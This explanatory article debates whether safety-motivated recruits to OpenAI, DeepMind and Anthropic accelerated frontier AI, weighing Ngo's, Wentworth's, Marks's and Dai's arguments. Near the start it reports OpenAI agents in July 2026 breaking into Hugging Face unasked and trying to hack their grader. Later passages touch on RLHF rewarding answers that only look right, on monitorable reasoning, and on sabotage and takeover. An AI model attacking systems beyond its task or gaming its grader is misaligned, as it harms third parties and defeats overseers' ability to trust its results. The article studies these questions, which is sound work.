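# Safety-motivated recruits who ended up advancing frontier AI capabilities

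## How work meant to reduce AI risk can speed up AI

AI safety is the field that studies the dangers of artificial intelligence and tries to reduce them. Since about 2010, many people who entered AI because they feared it have founded, funded or worked at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The best-known labs, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, all do safety research but also compete to advance AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. People inside and outside the field disagree about whether these recruits have made the world safer.

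Safety-motivated recruits fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, lists three kinds of danger: loss of control over AI systems, their use by criminals or terrorists for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and serious economic disruption. Early safety researchers were most concerned with loss of control. Alignment, the technical work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, addresses this danger. Amodei gives a recent example of alignment failing. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the software that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have done catastrophic harm.

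In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including lab heads Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. More than three years later, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) described AI leaders who acknowledged that the technology might be catastrophic while they raced to make it more powerful.

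### The plan: safety first, capabilities second

Much of the AI safety field fears AI but chose not to oppose its development, for reasons that go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, because too many independent powers could develop it and some would evade a ban. He thought people could still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, vaccines and antiviral drugs should come before biological weapons, and defenses against self-replicating nanomachines before the machines themselves.

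In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this premise the technological completion conjecture. It holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. On that view, cutting funds for a dangerous field achieves little in the long run, but *Differential technological development*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that changing the order in which technologies arrive can still make a great difference.

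Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened Bostrom's idea from technologies to ideas of every kind and applied it to AI. They recommended that work on AI safety outpace work on AI capability, so that the first superhuman AI systems are safe. LessWrong's *Differential intellectual progress* reproduces this recommendation and explains why capability gains alone raise the risk. Developing a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) requires knowing how to build it and how to make it safe, while developing an unsafe one requires only the first. Faster chips, better algorithms and larger datasets help both projects, but the safe one also needs safety knowledge that they don't provide.

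Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, summarizes the alignment community's plan as "differentially advancing alignment over capabilities". Richard Ngo worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, and now criticizes how the plan turned out. In his view, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the oldest AI safety organization, seems to have taken little practical guidance from it. The plan became more influential with the rise of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can and tend to justify a line of research by its expected consequences.

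When Bostrom first stated the idea, he favored getting superintelligence early and did not call for slowing AI down. He thought superintelligence could help with other dangers, such as nanotechnology, and that its own dangers would have to be faced at some point anyway. He also held that a development that helps attack and defense equally is neutral for security, but an advantage if a responsible country makes it. A reader could find in the same few pages reasons both to hold AI back until safety was ready and to make sure that careful people built it first.

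### How a safety career can do net harm

Three terms do most of the work in arguments over the record.

EA Forum's *Differential progress* defines differential progress as speeding up progress that reduces risk and delaying progress that increases it. In AI, this means that safety is further along when a given capability arrives. For example, researchers might finish a reliable test for deception before any model can deceive them well.

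The counterfactual is what would have happened if the person or group had acted otherwise. If a lab would have hired an equally good engineer a week later, the engineer who took the job sped the lab up by a week at most.

The sign of a career or an action is whether its total effect is good (positive) or bad (negative), regardless of its size. A researcher who makes models both much safer and much more powerful has had a large effect, but its sign may be unclear.

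Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI systems will arrive in ten years and adequate safety methods in eleven. A recruit then joins a lab and, over a career, brings the safety methods forward by six months and the dangerous systems forward by nine. Six months of safety progress would be an extraordinary achievement for one person, but the safety methods would now arrive fifteen months after the dangerous systems instead of twelve, so the career would have done harm on balance.

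That sum includes everything the recruit did, when it should include only what wouldn't have happened otherwise. Suppose rival labs would have made seven of the nine months of capability progress anyway. The recruit then added only two months of acceleration, against six months of safety work, and the net effect is positive. But the benefit needs the same adjustment. If other safety researchers would have done five of the six months of safety work, the recruit added one month of safety work and two of acceleration, and the net effect is negative again. People who discount the harm because "someone else would have built it" but count the benefit in full will nearly always reach a flattering answer.

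The sum also assumes that safety researchers can use every month of delay, which some of them dispute, and it ignores what AI might do for people in the meantime. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI can cure diseases, as some people expect, delaying it would also lead to deaths.

Career advisers are similarly uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* lists the risk of accelerating dangerous systems as a main cost of working at one. Its recommendation is "it's complicated", because a role at a frontier lab may be the most useful thing some readers could do, while some roles might be extremely harmful. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* notes that many ways into technical safety research also involve advancing capabilities, so the problem extends well beyond jobs with "capabilities" in the title. The experts it collects disagree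 about how worrying this is, and one thought effective altruists generally overstated the harm.

### Five routes to acceleration

Acceleration means making a given level of AI capability arrive earlier than it otherwise would have. A recruit can cause it by founding or funding a lab, contributing talent and credibility to one, inventing a commercially valuable technique, or drawing public attention to AI's power.

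A new lab raises capital, brings together researchers who might otherwise have worked apart, and gives existing labs another competitor to stay ahead of. Shane Legg gave talks on the risks of AGI before co-founding DeepMind. Dario Amodei ran OpenAI's safety team before leaving to start Anthropic.

Money given to an AI lab for safety reasons can still speed up AI, because it pays for computing power and salaries. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that took up AI safety as a focus area in 2016, gave OpenAI $30 million the following year, according to the online *Timeline of AI safety*. In 2022 the team behind the cryptocurrency firms FTX and Alameda Research, which was then also entering AI safety philanthropy, led a large investment round in Anthropic. How much such funding speeds up AI depends on whether others were ready to provide it. A modest grant to a young lab with few backers can matter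 more than a far larger investment in a company that many other investors want to fund.

Safety-motivated recruits also bring a lab credibility, which is harder to trace than their talent. Ngo's example is Paul Christiano, whose writings did much to persuade the field that scaling up ordinary machine learning might lead to AGI. Ngo argues that when Christiano went to work at OpenAI, people took the success of his predictions as a point in favor of OpenAI's whole strategy, including parts that Christiano had different reasons for working on, and that Christiano did not publicly correct them. This kind of credibility works by influencing other people's choices, such as whether a graduate accepts a job offer or a critic speaks up. Ngo admits that he voted down one of the few early posts about criticizing AI companies because he feared the community would alienate OpenAI. He is a participant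 with a case to make, and his testimony shows that the mechanism existed but not how many months it took off AI development.

Safety techniques can speed up AI because a model that does what its user wants is both better aligned, in one sense, and a better product. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to adopt some of these techniques quickly and use them for purposes their inventors did not have in mind. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. OpenAI used it in building ChatGPT.

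People can also speed up AI without writing code, by drawing attention to it. Those who warn that AI may soon be powerful enough to endanger civilization also tell investors and governments that it may soon be powerful. Research papers can have the same effect. Before leaving OpenAI, Amodei helped publish a paper on scaling laws, the regular way language models improve as developers increase their size, data and computing power. Ngo credits the paper with alerting academic researchers to the possibility of AGI, but is unsure what to conclude, since scientists are supposed to publish what they find. Attention also brings recruits and money to AI safety. The release of ChatGPT raised the profile of both AI and AI safety.

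One person can take several of these routes, as Amodei did, but they are still worth distinguishing because they differ greatly in how much that person's absence would have slowed progress. A lab with a thousand applicants can replace an engineer within weeks, while a founder or an early backer may take years to replace, or may never be replaced. An inventor falls in between, depending on how close the next group was to the same idea.

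### Who counts as safety-motivated

A safety-motivated recruit is someone who said, when entering AI as a founder, funder or employee, that they were doing so to reduce its dangers. Later accounts are poor evidence of their motives because by then they usually have a grievance, or a company or reputation to protect.

Amodei's case shows why the date of the evidence matters. His September 2026 essay opens by saying that he has worked on AI for twelve years because he believed it could dramatically raise the quality of human life. Judged by that sentence alone, he would not count as a safety-motivated recruit. But in 2016 he was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that helped to turn worries about AI into an experimental research program, and he then led safety work at OpenAI. That earlier record qualifies him, with the hope of benefits as a second motive. The two motives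 are compatible, and in the essay he describes struggling with both since Anthropic began.

Mixed cases are common. John Schulman, who was at OpenAI from the start, was sympathetic enough to safety to co-author *Concrete Problems* but worked mainly on reinforcement learning. Elon Musk was speaking publicly about AI's dangers in 2014, a year before OpenAI's founding, so he counts as a safety-motivated founder and backer even if he also had other motives. Hassabis signed the extinction statement thirteen years after DeepMind's founding, so his signature is not evidence of why he started the company.

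The test relies on the motives people state, which may not be their real ones. Altman defended rapid progress as good for safety. Ngo once gave those arguments the benefit of the doubt but now calls them lies. Ngo also admits to joining OpenAI in 2021 in large part for prestige and closeness to power. The test still uses stated reasons because they leave a record that others can check, while a stricter test would require knowing what people privately thought.

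### Chronology

The dates up to 2023 mostly follow the *Timeline of AI safety*.

- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- **2015:** Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others found OpenAI.
- **2017:** Open Philanthropy grants OpenAI $30 million.
- **2019:** OpenAI announces the language model GPT-2 and at first withholds the full version.
- **2020:** OpenAI unveils GPT-3, a much larger successor.
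- **2021:** Dario and Daniela Amodei start Anthropic with several others who had left OpenAI.
- **2022:** The FTX and Alameda team leads Anthropic's Series B investment round; in November OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments.
- **May 2023:** Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei sign the extinction statement.
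- **Early September 2026:** An Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that the industry has not absorbed the stakes of rushing toward superintelligence, as Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reports.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei calls for slower growth in AI capabilities, and Altman agrees the same day, as Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports.

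## The case that safety-motivated recruits made AI riskier

The harshest reading of this history is that people who feared AI made it more dangerous by going to work on it. Put in full, the argument runs:

1. Safety-motivated recruits were pivotal at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.
2. Their work made dangerous AI systems arrive sooner.
3. The safety they bought in exchange was small, or would have come anyway.
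4. So the recruits did more harm than good.

Not everyone who defends this case accepts all of it. Ngo argues for the first two claims and much of the third, but explicitly declines to conclude that acceleration was bad for the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draws that conclusion about OpenAI. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the strategy was wrong from the start by ordinary moral standards, without any need to weigh its effects. Remmelt Ellen, another critic of the labs, objects that the safety community has kept sending them staff.

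### Recruits at all three labs

Ngo's best example is the chatbots that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic developed in 2022. In *What just happened?*, he traces ChatGPT, Sparrow and Claude to projects on which safety-minded researchers did central work. Some of these researchers moved between labs and took their methods with them. Geoffrey Irving, for instance, worked on human feedback at OpenAI, then led the development of Sparrow at DeepMind.

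Ngo also argues that a fairly small group mattered so much because people who worried about AGI took it seriously in the 2010s, when most machine learning researchers did not. They were therefore quicker to bet on methods that might lead to it. He claims they produced orders of magnitude more capabilities progress than equally smart mainstream researchers, even when that wasn't their goal. He offers no measurement for this, and it would be hard to make one. But the weaker claim that believing in AGI early gave people a professional advantage in building it is plausible.

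The harm argument requires only that these recruits sped AI up, even if it would have advanced without them. The journalist Karen Hao has written that the race to build giant language models could only have started at OpenAI. Ngo thinks she is wrong, because computing power was getting cheaper for everyone. The size of the speedup is guesswork. One commenter on *What just happened?*, who disputes much of it, estimated without showing a calculation that the safety community accelerated AI by two to four years at the very most. Even two years would be a great deal of time, and four is roughly the period from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2026.

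Yudkowsky objects to the founding of OpenAI itself. In remarks reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he recalls that a conference on the looming risk of AI disaster led to OpenAI, "basically the worst possible way of doing anything". He thought the danger was that nobody knew how to build AI safely, which openness and speed would make worse. The founders, in his view, acted as if the danger was that a secretive elite would get AI first, so they wanted to open everything up and speed everything up. Elsewhere he has written that the harm from OpenAI's launch outweighs everything else its founders have done in their lives. That judgment rests on his view that unsafe superintelligence would very probably kill everyone. Someone who puts that risk at five percent could accept his whole account of 2015 and still think the launch was a reasonable gamble.

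Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, criticizes the supply of labor to AI labs. He describes asking 80,000 Hours to account for the lab jobs on its job board. It took down one of the positions he had flagged, for a software engineer on a team handling human data, but kept others that in his view help labs grow commercially, with titles such as prompt engineer, product research engineer and IT support. It also continued to describe its listings as handpicked to help readers tackle the world's most pressing problems, and Anthropic as a safety and research company. Ellen argues that a reader who wants to reduce AI risk may take such a job believing that it does so, when the work mainly helps a company to scale. His exchange with 80,000 Hours shows that the safety community was endorsing ordinary company jobs, but not how many people took them or whether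 the labs would have struggled to fill them otherwise.

### "Someone else will do it"

The natural defense of a recruit who speeds up AI is that someone else would soon have done the same. If a rival was about to release a chatbot, releasing one first speeds AI up by only the weeks or months between the two releases.

Ngo thinks this defense fails in the most important case. He doesn't clearly remember how the ChatGPT team justified the launch in safety terms, but expects they reasoned that someone else would do it if they didn't. The main candidates were teams at DeepMind and Anthropic, and those teams also included researchers who said they were motivated by alignment and were telling themselves the same thing.

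Suppose three labs are each close to releasing a chatbot that will set off a race. If any one of them holds back, another releases two months later. If all three hold back, the next company takes two years to release one. Each team correctly concludes that its own release brings the race forward by two months, but together they bring it forward by two years. Their separate estimates add up to only six months, so no team holds itself responsible for the other eighteen.

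Each team mistakenly treats the other labs' behavior as fixed, even though people at those labs share the same worries, read the same arguments, and might well have accepted an agreement to wait. Ngo calls the result a colossal coordination failure. Anthropic held back an early version of Claude, and OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. One lab's restraint therefore achieved little, as the defense predicts, but the objection is that the recruits didn't seriously try to get all the labs to hold back.

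As a remedy, Ngo proposes that people assume they are choosing for a much wider group than themselves. He argues that others will copy what they do, or feel freer to do it because they did. He adds that people who are right about one unusual problem are more likely to be right about others, so their work may have more effect than they expect. He also considers underestimating one's influence a worse error than overestimating it, because it means one's choices mattered far more than one thought. He compares clever arguments about one's effect "on the margin" to a fund manager's promise to ride a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. The manager might succeed, but he has to guess what other investors will do while they are guessing the same about him.

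The strength of this argument depends on who the "someone else" was. Google Brain, Facebook's AI laboratory, Nvidia and many university groups were also working on AI, and most of their researchers were not in the field because they feared it. If they were six months behind, a pact among the safety-minded to hold back would have delayed progress by about six months. There is also a small test case for keeping quiet. More than a year before it was common knowledge, Janus, a pseudonymous independent researcher, knew that language models do better when a prompt gets them to write out their reasoning step by step. Ngo praises Janus for not publicizing this widely. But another commenter, who had pressed the research group EleutherAI to keep the same technique quiet, now says it is unclear whether that made any difference and isn't sure about doing it again. Other people found the technique, and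 the silence delayed this one idea by perhaps a year.

The rule of choosing for a whole group can also support joining a lab. If everyone who worries about AI refused to work at a frontier lab, the labs would move more slowly, but nobody inside them would be worried. One of Ngo's critics made roughly this argument in reply to him. The rule alone therefore doesn't settle whether a recruit raises or lowers risk, though it does rule out the excuse that somebody equally worried was about to do the same thing.

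### Was the safety work worth much?

Ngo thinks the gain in safety was disappointing, though a large one might have justified the acceleration. Researchers justified work on human feedback as a first step toward scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. He writes that, to a first approximation, the next step never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research of this kind at OpenAI, and neither got very far.

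Capabilities work may also have drawn these people away from alignment research. A commenter on Ngo's post estimated that 90 percent of Anthropic's people work on capabilities. The commenter thought that if safety-minded people had refused such work, most of them would have gone into alignment, at independent organizations or in bigger safety teams at other companies. Alignment might then have been further along by the time AI reached today's level of capability, even if AI had taken longer to get there.

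Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, replied that this part of the case is unproven. He accepted many of Ngo's examples of acceleration. He also said that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that if those choices made things worse, he ought to rethink his own career. But he thought Ngo assumed the benefits were close to zero. Ngo answered that a proper estimate would require judging counterfactuals that he doesn't think anyone can judge reliably. That leaves the harm argument without an estimate of the benefits, which is the evidence it most needs.

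Raymond Arnold, who writes on LessWrong as Raemon, offered an argument that doesn't depend on measuring any particular project. It builds on a distinction Wei Dai drew in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). Company leaders and policymakers can see and understand a legible problem, such as a chatbot insulting customers, so they are unlikely to allow an AI system to be deployed until it is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy the system without solving the problem or even knowing it exists. Dai's examples include open questions in philosophy that might affect what an advanced AI system ought to do.

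If leaders will delay deployment until the legible problems are solved, then solving one of them brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible ones. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, much like work on capabilities, and that the best thing to do is make an illegible problem legible. He considers this almost as good as solving the problem, because it gives other people a reason to delay until someone does.

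Arnold also argues that companies sooner or later run into something like the Hugging Face break-in, after which executives and politicians take notice and researchers have real examples of misalignment to study. Suppose this happens when AI reaches a certain level, and AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe three years later. If recruits help the industry reach that level in 2026 instead of 2030, the world still gets three years to work on a problem that everyone can now see, but it loses four earlier years in which people could have thought about problems that nobody could yet demonstrate. Starting work on the visible problem earlier adds nothing, because companies would have paid for that work anyway once the problem started to cost them money.

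Arnold grants that most research on illegible problems might be useless, but he thinks some could succeed, and that even knowing which approaches fail would help when the crisis comes. He also allows that there might be good arguments for commercially useful safety work, for example that slow progress now means faster progress later, or that early safety work shapes a company's culture. Without a specific argument of that kind, he considers such work "probably worse than useless" by default.

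An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion from incentives. Companies spend on safety up to the point where it stops being profitable, so outside money for the same kind of work largely replaces what they would have spent. Safety work can also prevent the small, visible accidents that persuade governments to act, so preventing them may do slight harm while AI systems are still too weak to take over.

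### Fixing a problem is easier than stopping for it

One commenter made the good point that Arnold's argument conflates two standards. A problem may be obvious enough for a company to assign engineers to it, but not obvious enough for the world to stop until they solve it. Only the second standard guarantees the three years in the example. A company under competitive pressure might spend a month on a patch that hides the symptom, then release the model. In that case, it would matter a lot whether someone had already spent years on a better solution.

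Recent events support the reply. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts, a highly legible failure. About a week later, as a commenter on Dai's post pointed out, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. The commenter calls Dai's premise "the halt assumption" and doubts that powerful people will stop AI development just because they can see something is wrong with it.

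The commenter who answered Arnold still accepted a weaker version of his argument. The easier a problem is to see, the more effort it will eventually attract, so one person's early work on it counts for less than it seems to. The commenter thought it would be better to make problems easier to see, and that most of Anthropic's technical staff would probably do more good working for an outside or government evaluator.

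The essay on incentives says that until recently companies had little commercial reason to do safety work that bears on extinction, and that the Hugging Face break-in changed this. If so, the argument is more useful for choosing a project in 2027 than for judging what recruits did in 2017. It applies best to work on human feedback, which improved products almost immediately, and much less well to early attempts to understand how neural networks work internally, for which there was no commercial demand. The essay also denies that safety work inside companies is useless, because people who care about the real problem are needed to keep a company from hiding it behind superficial fixes.

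Dai reports another of Christiano's defenses, that solving a hidden problem may first require solving a visible one. Researchers would then have to learn to align today's models before they could align much stronger ones. Dai replies that there may be still more obscure problems that are safer and more valuable to work on. Wentworth makes a harsher criticism in a comment on Dai's post. He thinks progress on visible problems often makes the hidden ones worse, and he isn't very worried about it creating false confidence. His central example is human feedback. Training on human approval rewards answers that look right to the person rating them, and a model can learn to produce those without becoming more trustworthy.

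### The argument from ordinary ethics

If nobody can reliably estimate the net effect, one response is to withhold judgment on it, as Ngo does. He is confident only that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, a pattern he calls pessimization, shouldn't have great power.

Wentworth responds that the recruits never needed that calculation. For most of the choices they faced, he suggests asking a five-year-old. The simple rules he has in mind are to say true things, not to hide your views for strategic reasons, not to speed up a technology that you think may kill everyone, and not to found a company to build it. He doesn't defend conventional morality in general, but he thinks that effective altruists and AI safety people have not done better with their cleverer reasoning than they would have by following these rules.

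In a comment on *What just happened?*, he writes that he could very likely earn ten times his present income in a capabilities job, but would much rather not die. He argues that taking money to hasten extinction looks idiotic to someone who keeps that in view. He admits that the obvious answer is sometimes wrong and that a risky tradeoff can make sense, but he is suspicious of anyone who starts on the complicated reasoning without ever having felt the force of the obvious answer.

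He was replying to Jan Kulveit, whose Prague research group had tried this kind of restraint. In early 2023 its members discussed several ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to write down intermediate thoughts. They saw these as easy capability gains, so they published nothing about them and went on with theoretical work. Kulveit says the group got almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and raising money, whereas if it had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and made its members famous. He doubts that most people can keep making such sacrifices. Wentworth thinks trouble with staff and money is far better than the alternative. Both can be right, since the correct choice may still be too hard for most people to keep making.

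The argument is strongest for people who share Wentworth's estimate of the danger. Many recruits also hoped that AI would cure diseases and end poverty, and someone who expects those benefits and thinks catastrophe unlikely isn't breaking a five-year-old's rule by helping to build it. The rule plainly forbids a person who expects AI to cause extinction from starting a company to build more powerful AI, but it is less help to a researcher who wants to make a model more honest, knows that an honest model will also sell better, and has to decide whether this work counts as speeding AI up.

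## The case that their presence did more good than harm

Defenders of the recruits start from the premise that somebody was going to build powerful AI, so people who feared it could decide only whether to be among the builders. Anthropic makes a similar argument, calling its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet." The Hacker News user kouteiheika quoted the passage to mock it, asking how a company that works with the US Department of Defense could claim to be about safety.

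A commenter on *What just happened?*, who encourages people to work at frontier labs, made the case most fully. The commenter argued that someone will build AI, so the people who do had better care about extinction. In the commenter's view, if everyone worried about AI had given up any work that might speed it up fifteen years ago, Google, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on, more slowly and with less focus. When AI became dangerous, no lab heads would be on record calling it a risk, anyone who warned senators would look like a complete outsider, and the labs would campaign against them. The extra years might not have helped much either, because researchers afraid of contributing to capabilities would have avoided looking closely at how AI systems learn, and would have had to solve alignment in theory, at the first attempt.

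The commenter said this view rests on the beliefs that success at alignment depends heavily on how careful the builders are and that nobody is likely to stop AI from being built. If both are true, telling worried people to stay away mostly changes who does the work, because the lab can replace an engineer who refuses on principle in a few weeks, and the replacement may not share that engineer's concerns.

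Some evidence suggests that worried insiders are useful. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies, warns that AI may soon improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that society may need a way to gain time. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so the warning can't be dismissed as coming from outsiders. Anthropic employees accounted for 533 of the signatories, compared with 191 from Google, a far larger company, so the concern is concentrated where the recruits went. But *Pacing the Frontier* also says that competition keeps any one company from slowing down, and the recruits had increased the number of competitors.

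It is also unclear how much of the concern inside labs came from the recruits. One critic thinks that the big companies took the risk seriously once AI capabilities impressed them, and that famous AI scientists had known the arguments all along. On this view, researchers would have become just as worried at the same level of capability, regardless of who reached it. Meta did not enter AI out of fear of it, so the 62 signatures from its employees slightly support this view.

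Ngo replied to the commenter that the safety community has been far too ready to believe people who say they care about extinction, and that what matters is whether the concern reliably shapes their decisions. The commenter partly agreed, and worried about encouraging people who accept the danger in the abstract but treat AI as a cool toy.

### Counting the good but not the harm

Another commenter on *What just happened?* called this kind of reasoning "accounting fraud", because it assumes that the good a person did depended on them but the harm would have happened anyway. In the scenario above without the recruits, other people do all of their engineering, so the recruits bear no blame for speeding AI up. But nobody else gives their warnings or does their safety research, so they get full credit for those.

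A defender replied that secret research would continue even if commercial research stopped, and that a lab that refused to race commercially would still need models about as good as its rivals' to have any influence on safety. This is a reason for a careful lab to keep up, but it doesn't rebut the charge, because it takes the rivals' progress as given.

It is sometimes reasonable, though, to treat a recruit's capabilities work as easier to replace than their safety work. In 2026, when investors are pouring money into AI and thousands of engineers want to work on it, a lab can probably replace a programmer more easily than someone who will insist on testing a model for deception. This defense is much weaker for the founders and researchers of the 2010s, because so few people then took AGI seriously that the recruits were hard to replace, both as builders and as people worried about the risks.

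Earlier recruits also made the premise that AI was coming anyway more accurate. Ngo complains that Amodei, by racing on behalf of OpenAI, did much to create the problem he now says he is solving by racing on behalf of Anthropic. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2023 could reasonably take the race as given, but the safety-motivated recruits as a group can't, since some of them helped start it. A new lab also makes the race harder to end, because one more company has to agree to stop.

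### Crediting the movement with its benefits

The critics can also be asked to be consistent. This demand came up in a 2026 exchange about capacity-building (recruiting and training people to work on AI risk, for example through university groups, courses and fellowships). One participant argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, products of capacity-building, and that if they count among its results, it has probably done far more harm than good.

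Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts the harms that broadly has to count the benefits as broadly. The movement is well known for having long worried about AI for altruistic reasons and for trying to solve the problem. It is also one of the few groups people turn to when working out what to do about AI. Habryka thought these benefits might outweigh the harm from acceleration, but he still found it "pretty plausible" that the net effect was negative.

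A third participant was more confident that the world would be worse off without the movement. They doubted that a world with slower AI progress would have used the extra time to prepare, and expected it to face the same risks "more blindly".

The benefits are roughly a research field, policy attention and public concern. The best evidence on the research field comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose capacity-building team gave away more than $150 million in 2025. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by team member Asya Bergal, describes the team's surveys. In 2023 the team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 60 percent named a program or organization that the team funded among their top four influences. A quarter named a university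 group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours.

These figures probably make the programs look more effective than they were. The team found some of its respondents through the organizations it was evaluating, and respondents knew which funder was asking. Some respondents also worked at AI labs, so the survey shows that recruiting changes careers, but not that the changes are good. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* acknowledges that advanced language models caused some of the field's growth by making everyone more interested in AI. Citing a Coefficient Giving survey, it argues that the field would have grown much less without active recruiting, though 80,000 Hours is itself one of the recruiters.

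Recruiting that sent equal numbers of people into capabilities and safety work might still help, because safety is a much smaller field. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 500 to each. The ratio falls from ten to one to seven to one. MATS, a research training program, reports that its alumni hold about eight safety jobs for every capabilities job. But some jobs with "safety" in the title also speed AI up, so the count may overstate the program's benefit. A better ratio also doesn't help if AI arrives sooner and leaves the safety researchers less time.

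On policy, *Best practices already exist* reports that 39 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. It calls the existence of competent government AI agencies "a small miracle" and attributes it largely to a decade of recruiting and training. Its author discloses having founded one of the training programs. Congressional discussion began to grow just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the product and the movement's arguments probably both contributed.

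The movement's long record has also helped people who argue for regulation. When AI researcher David Krueger appeared before Canadian members of parliament, he had to address the suspicion that talk of extinction is a corporate publicity stunt. According to openparliament.ca, he answered that he had been in the field for much longer than OpenAI or Anthropic had existed, and that the concerns go back decades. This answer works because people were worried before there was a company to promote, so it supports the movement's early writers and researchers more than those who later joined the labs.

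The main weakness of Habryka's argument as a defense of the recruits is that the movement could have written the books, trained the researchers and lobbied the governments without also founding and staffing AI companies. One commenter on *What just happened?* thought it implausible that the safety community had left alignment worse off, at each level of capability, than if it had never existed. But the commenter found it plausible that the community had done worse than it would have under some obvious alternatives, such as staying out of the labs. Another objected that this is a strange standard for saying that a group has defeated its own goals. By that standard, the objector argued, effective altruists have harmed animal welfare, because more of them could have worked on it instead of on the long-term future.

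The objection is right about the word "harmed", but the alternatives still matter. Comparing the world with one that never had the movement can show whether we should be glad it existed, but not whether its members should have joined labs, since most of the benefits would have remained if they hadn't. Habryka himself thinks that some capacity-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. Roughly, he considers it good when it helps people understand what is going on, and bad when it sends them to places where the incentives favor building more powerful AI or gaining personal power. The labs are the obvious example of such places.

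### How today's AI could be worse

In his reply to *What just happened?*, Marks, who works at Anthropic, makes a defense of alignment work that applies directly to labs like his. He thinks this work was basically bound to make AI more commercially valuable, and so to speed it up, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. Even a method designed for a much deeper problem would probably make today's chatbots better behaved. He therefore considers evidence that alignment work sped AI up "far from decisive" and wants to know what people got in return.

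Part of Marks's answer is that today's AI could be much worse. Current systems could do a great deal of damage, and he thinks they mostly don't because they refrain from it, with some help from safeguards. They also roughly narrate their reasoning in text that people can monitor, when they might have reasoned in a form nobody could read. And they are useful for tasks whose results are hard to score, such as investigating how another AI system behaves. Marks imagines AI that is useless for that kind of work but superb at increasing the money in a bank account or an app's daily users.

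These differences matter most if developers plan to make AI safe one generation at a time. Each generation has to be safe enough not to take over, and useful and honest enough to help people make the next one safe. A model that is slightly less inclined to sabotage safety research makes every later model more likely to be safe. Ngo objects that developers have no reliable measure of how close a model is to taking over, so they could keep believing the plan was working until it failed.

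Another commenter objected to Marks's comparison with a worse world in which nobody aligned the models but companies released them at the same rate. The commenter argued that a company that ships something too destructive gets sued or regulated, and one that can't release its models struggles to raise money for the next ones. Without alignment work, we might therefore have had weaker AI instead of equally powerful and more dangerous AI. This is a strong objection, but like Dai's argument it depends on companies holding back models that misbehave, which the Grok episode makes doubtful. Without alignment work, the industry would probably have moved more slowly but still released models that behave worse than today's.

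The accounting problem also applies to Marks's list. He says all three advantages probably owe a lot to developers building AI from language models, which he considers safer than the likely alternatives. Recruits deserve credit for that choice only if they made language models arrive sooner or become more dominant, in which case they also bear responsibility for the acceleration that followed. If language models would have become dominant anyway, the recruits bear little responsibility for the acceleration but also deserve much less credit for the advantages.

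Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected, but attributes most of this to luck. Marks accepts that there has been plenty of luck and that it needs to be separated from other causes, but neither of them offers a way to do this.

He also concedes that the old argument that faster progress now would mean slower progress later was "bad or half-baked in retrospect". He admits that people see the effects of what they do more easily than the effects of what they decline to do, which biases them toward action and toward gaining power. To test whether his own research mainly helps Anthropic to win, he suggests asking whether it would be good if every AI developer knew about it. But he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of the work makes models more valuable and he would have to fight colleagues over releasing it. He says this may be a bad sign.

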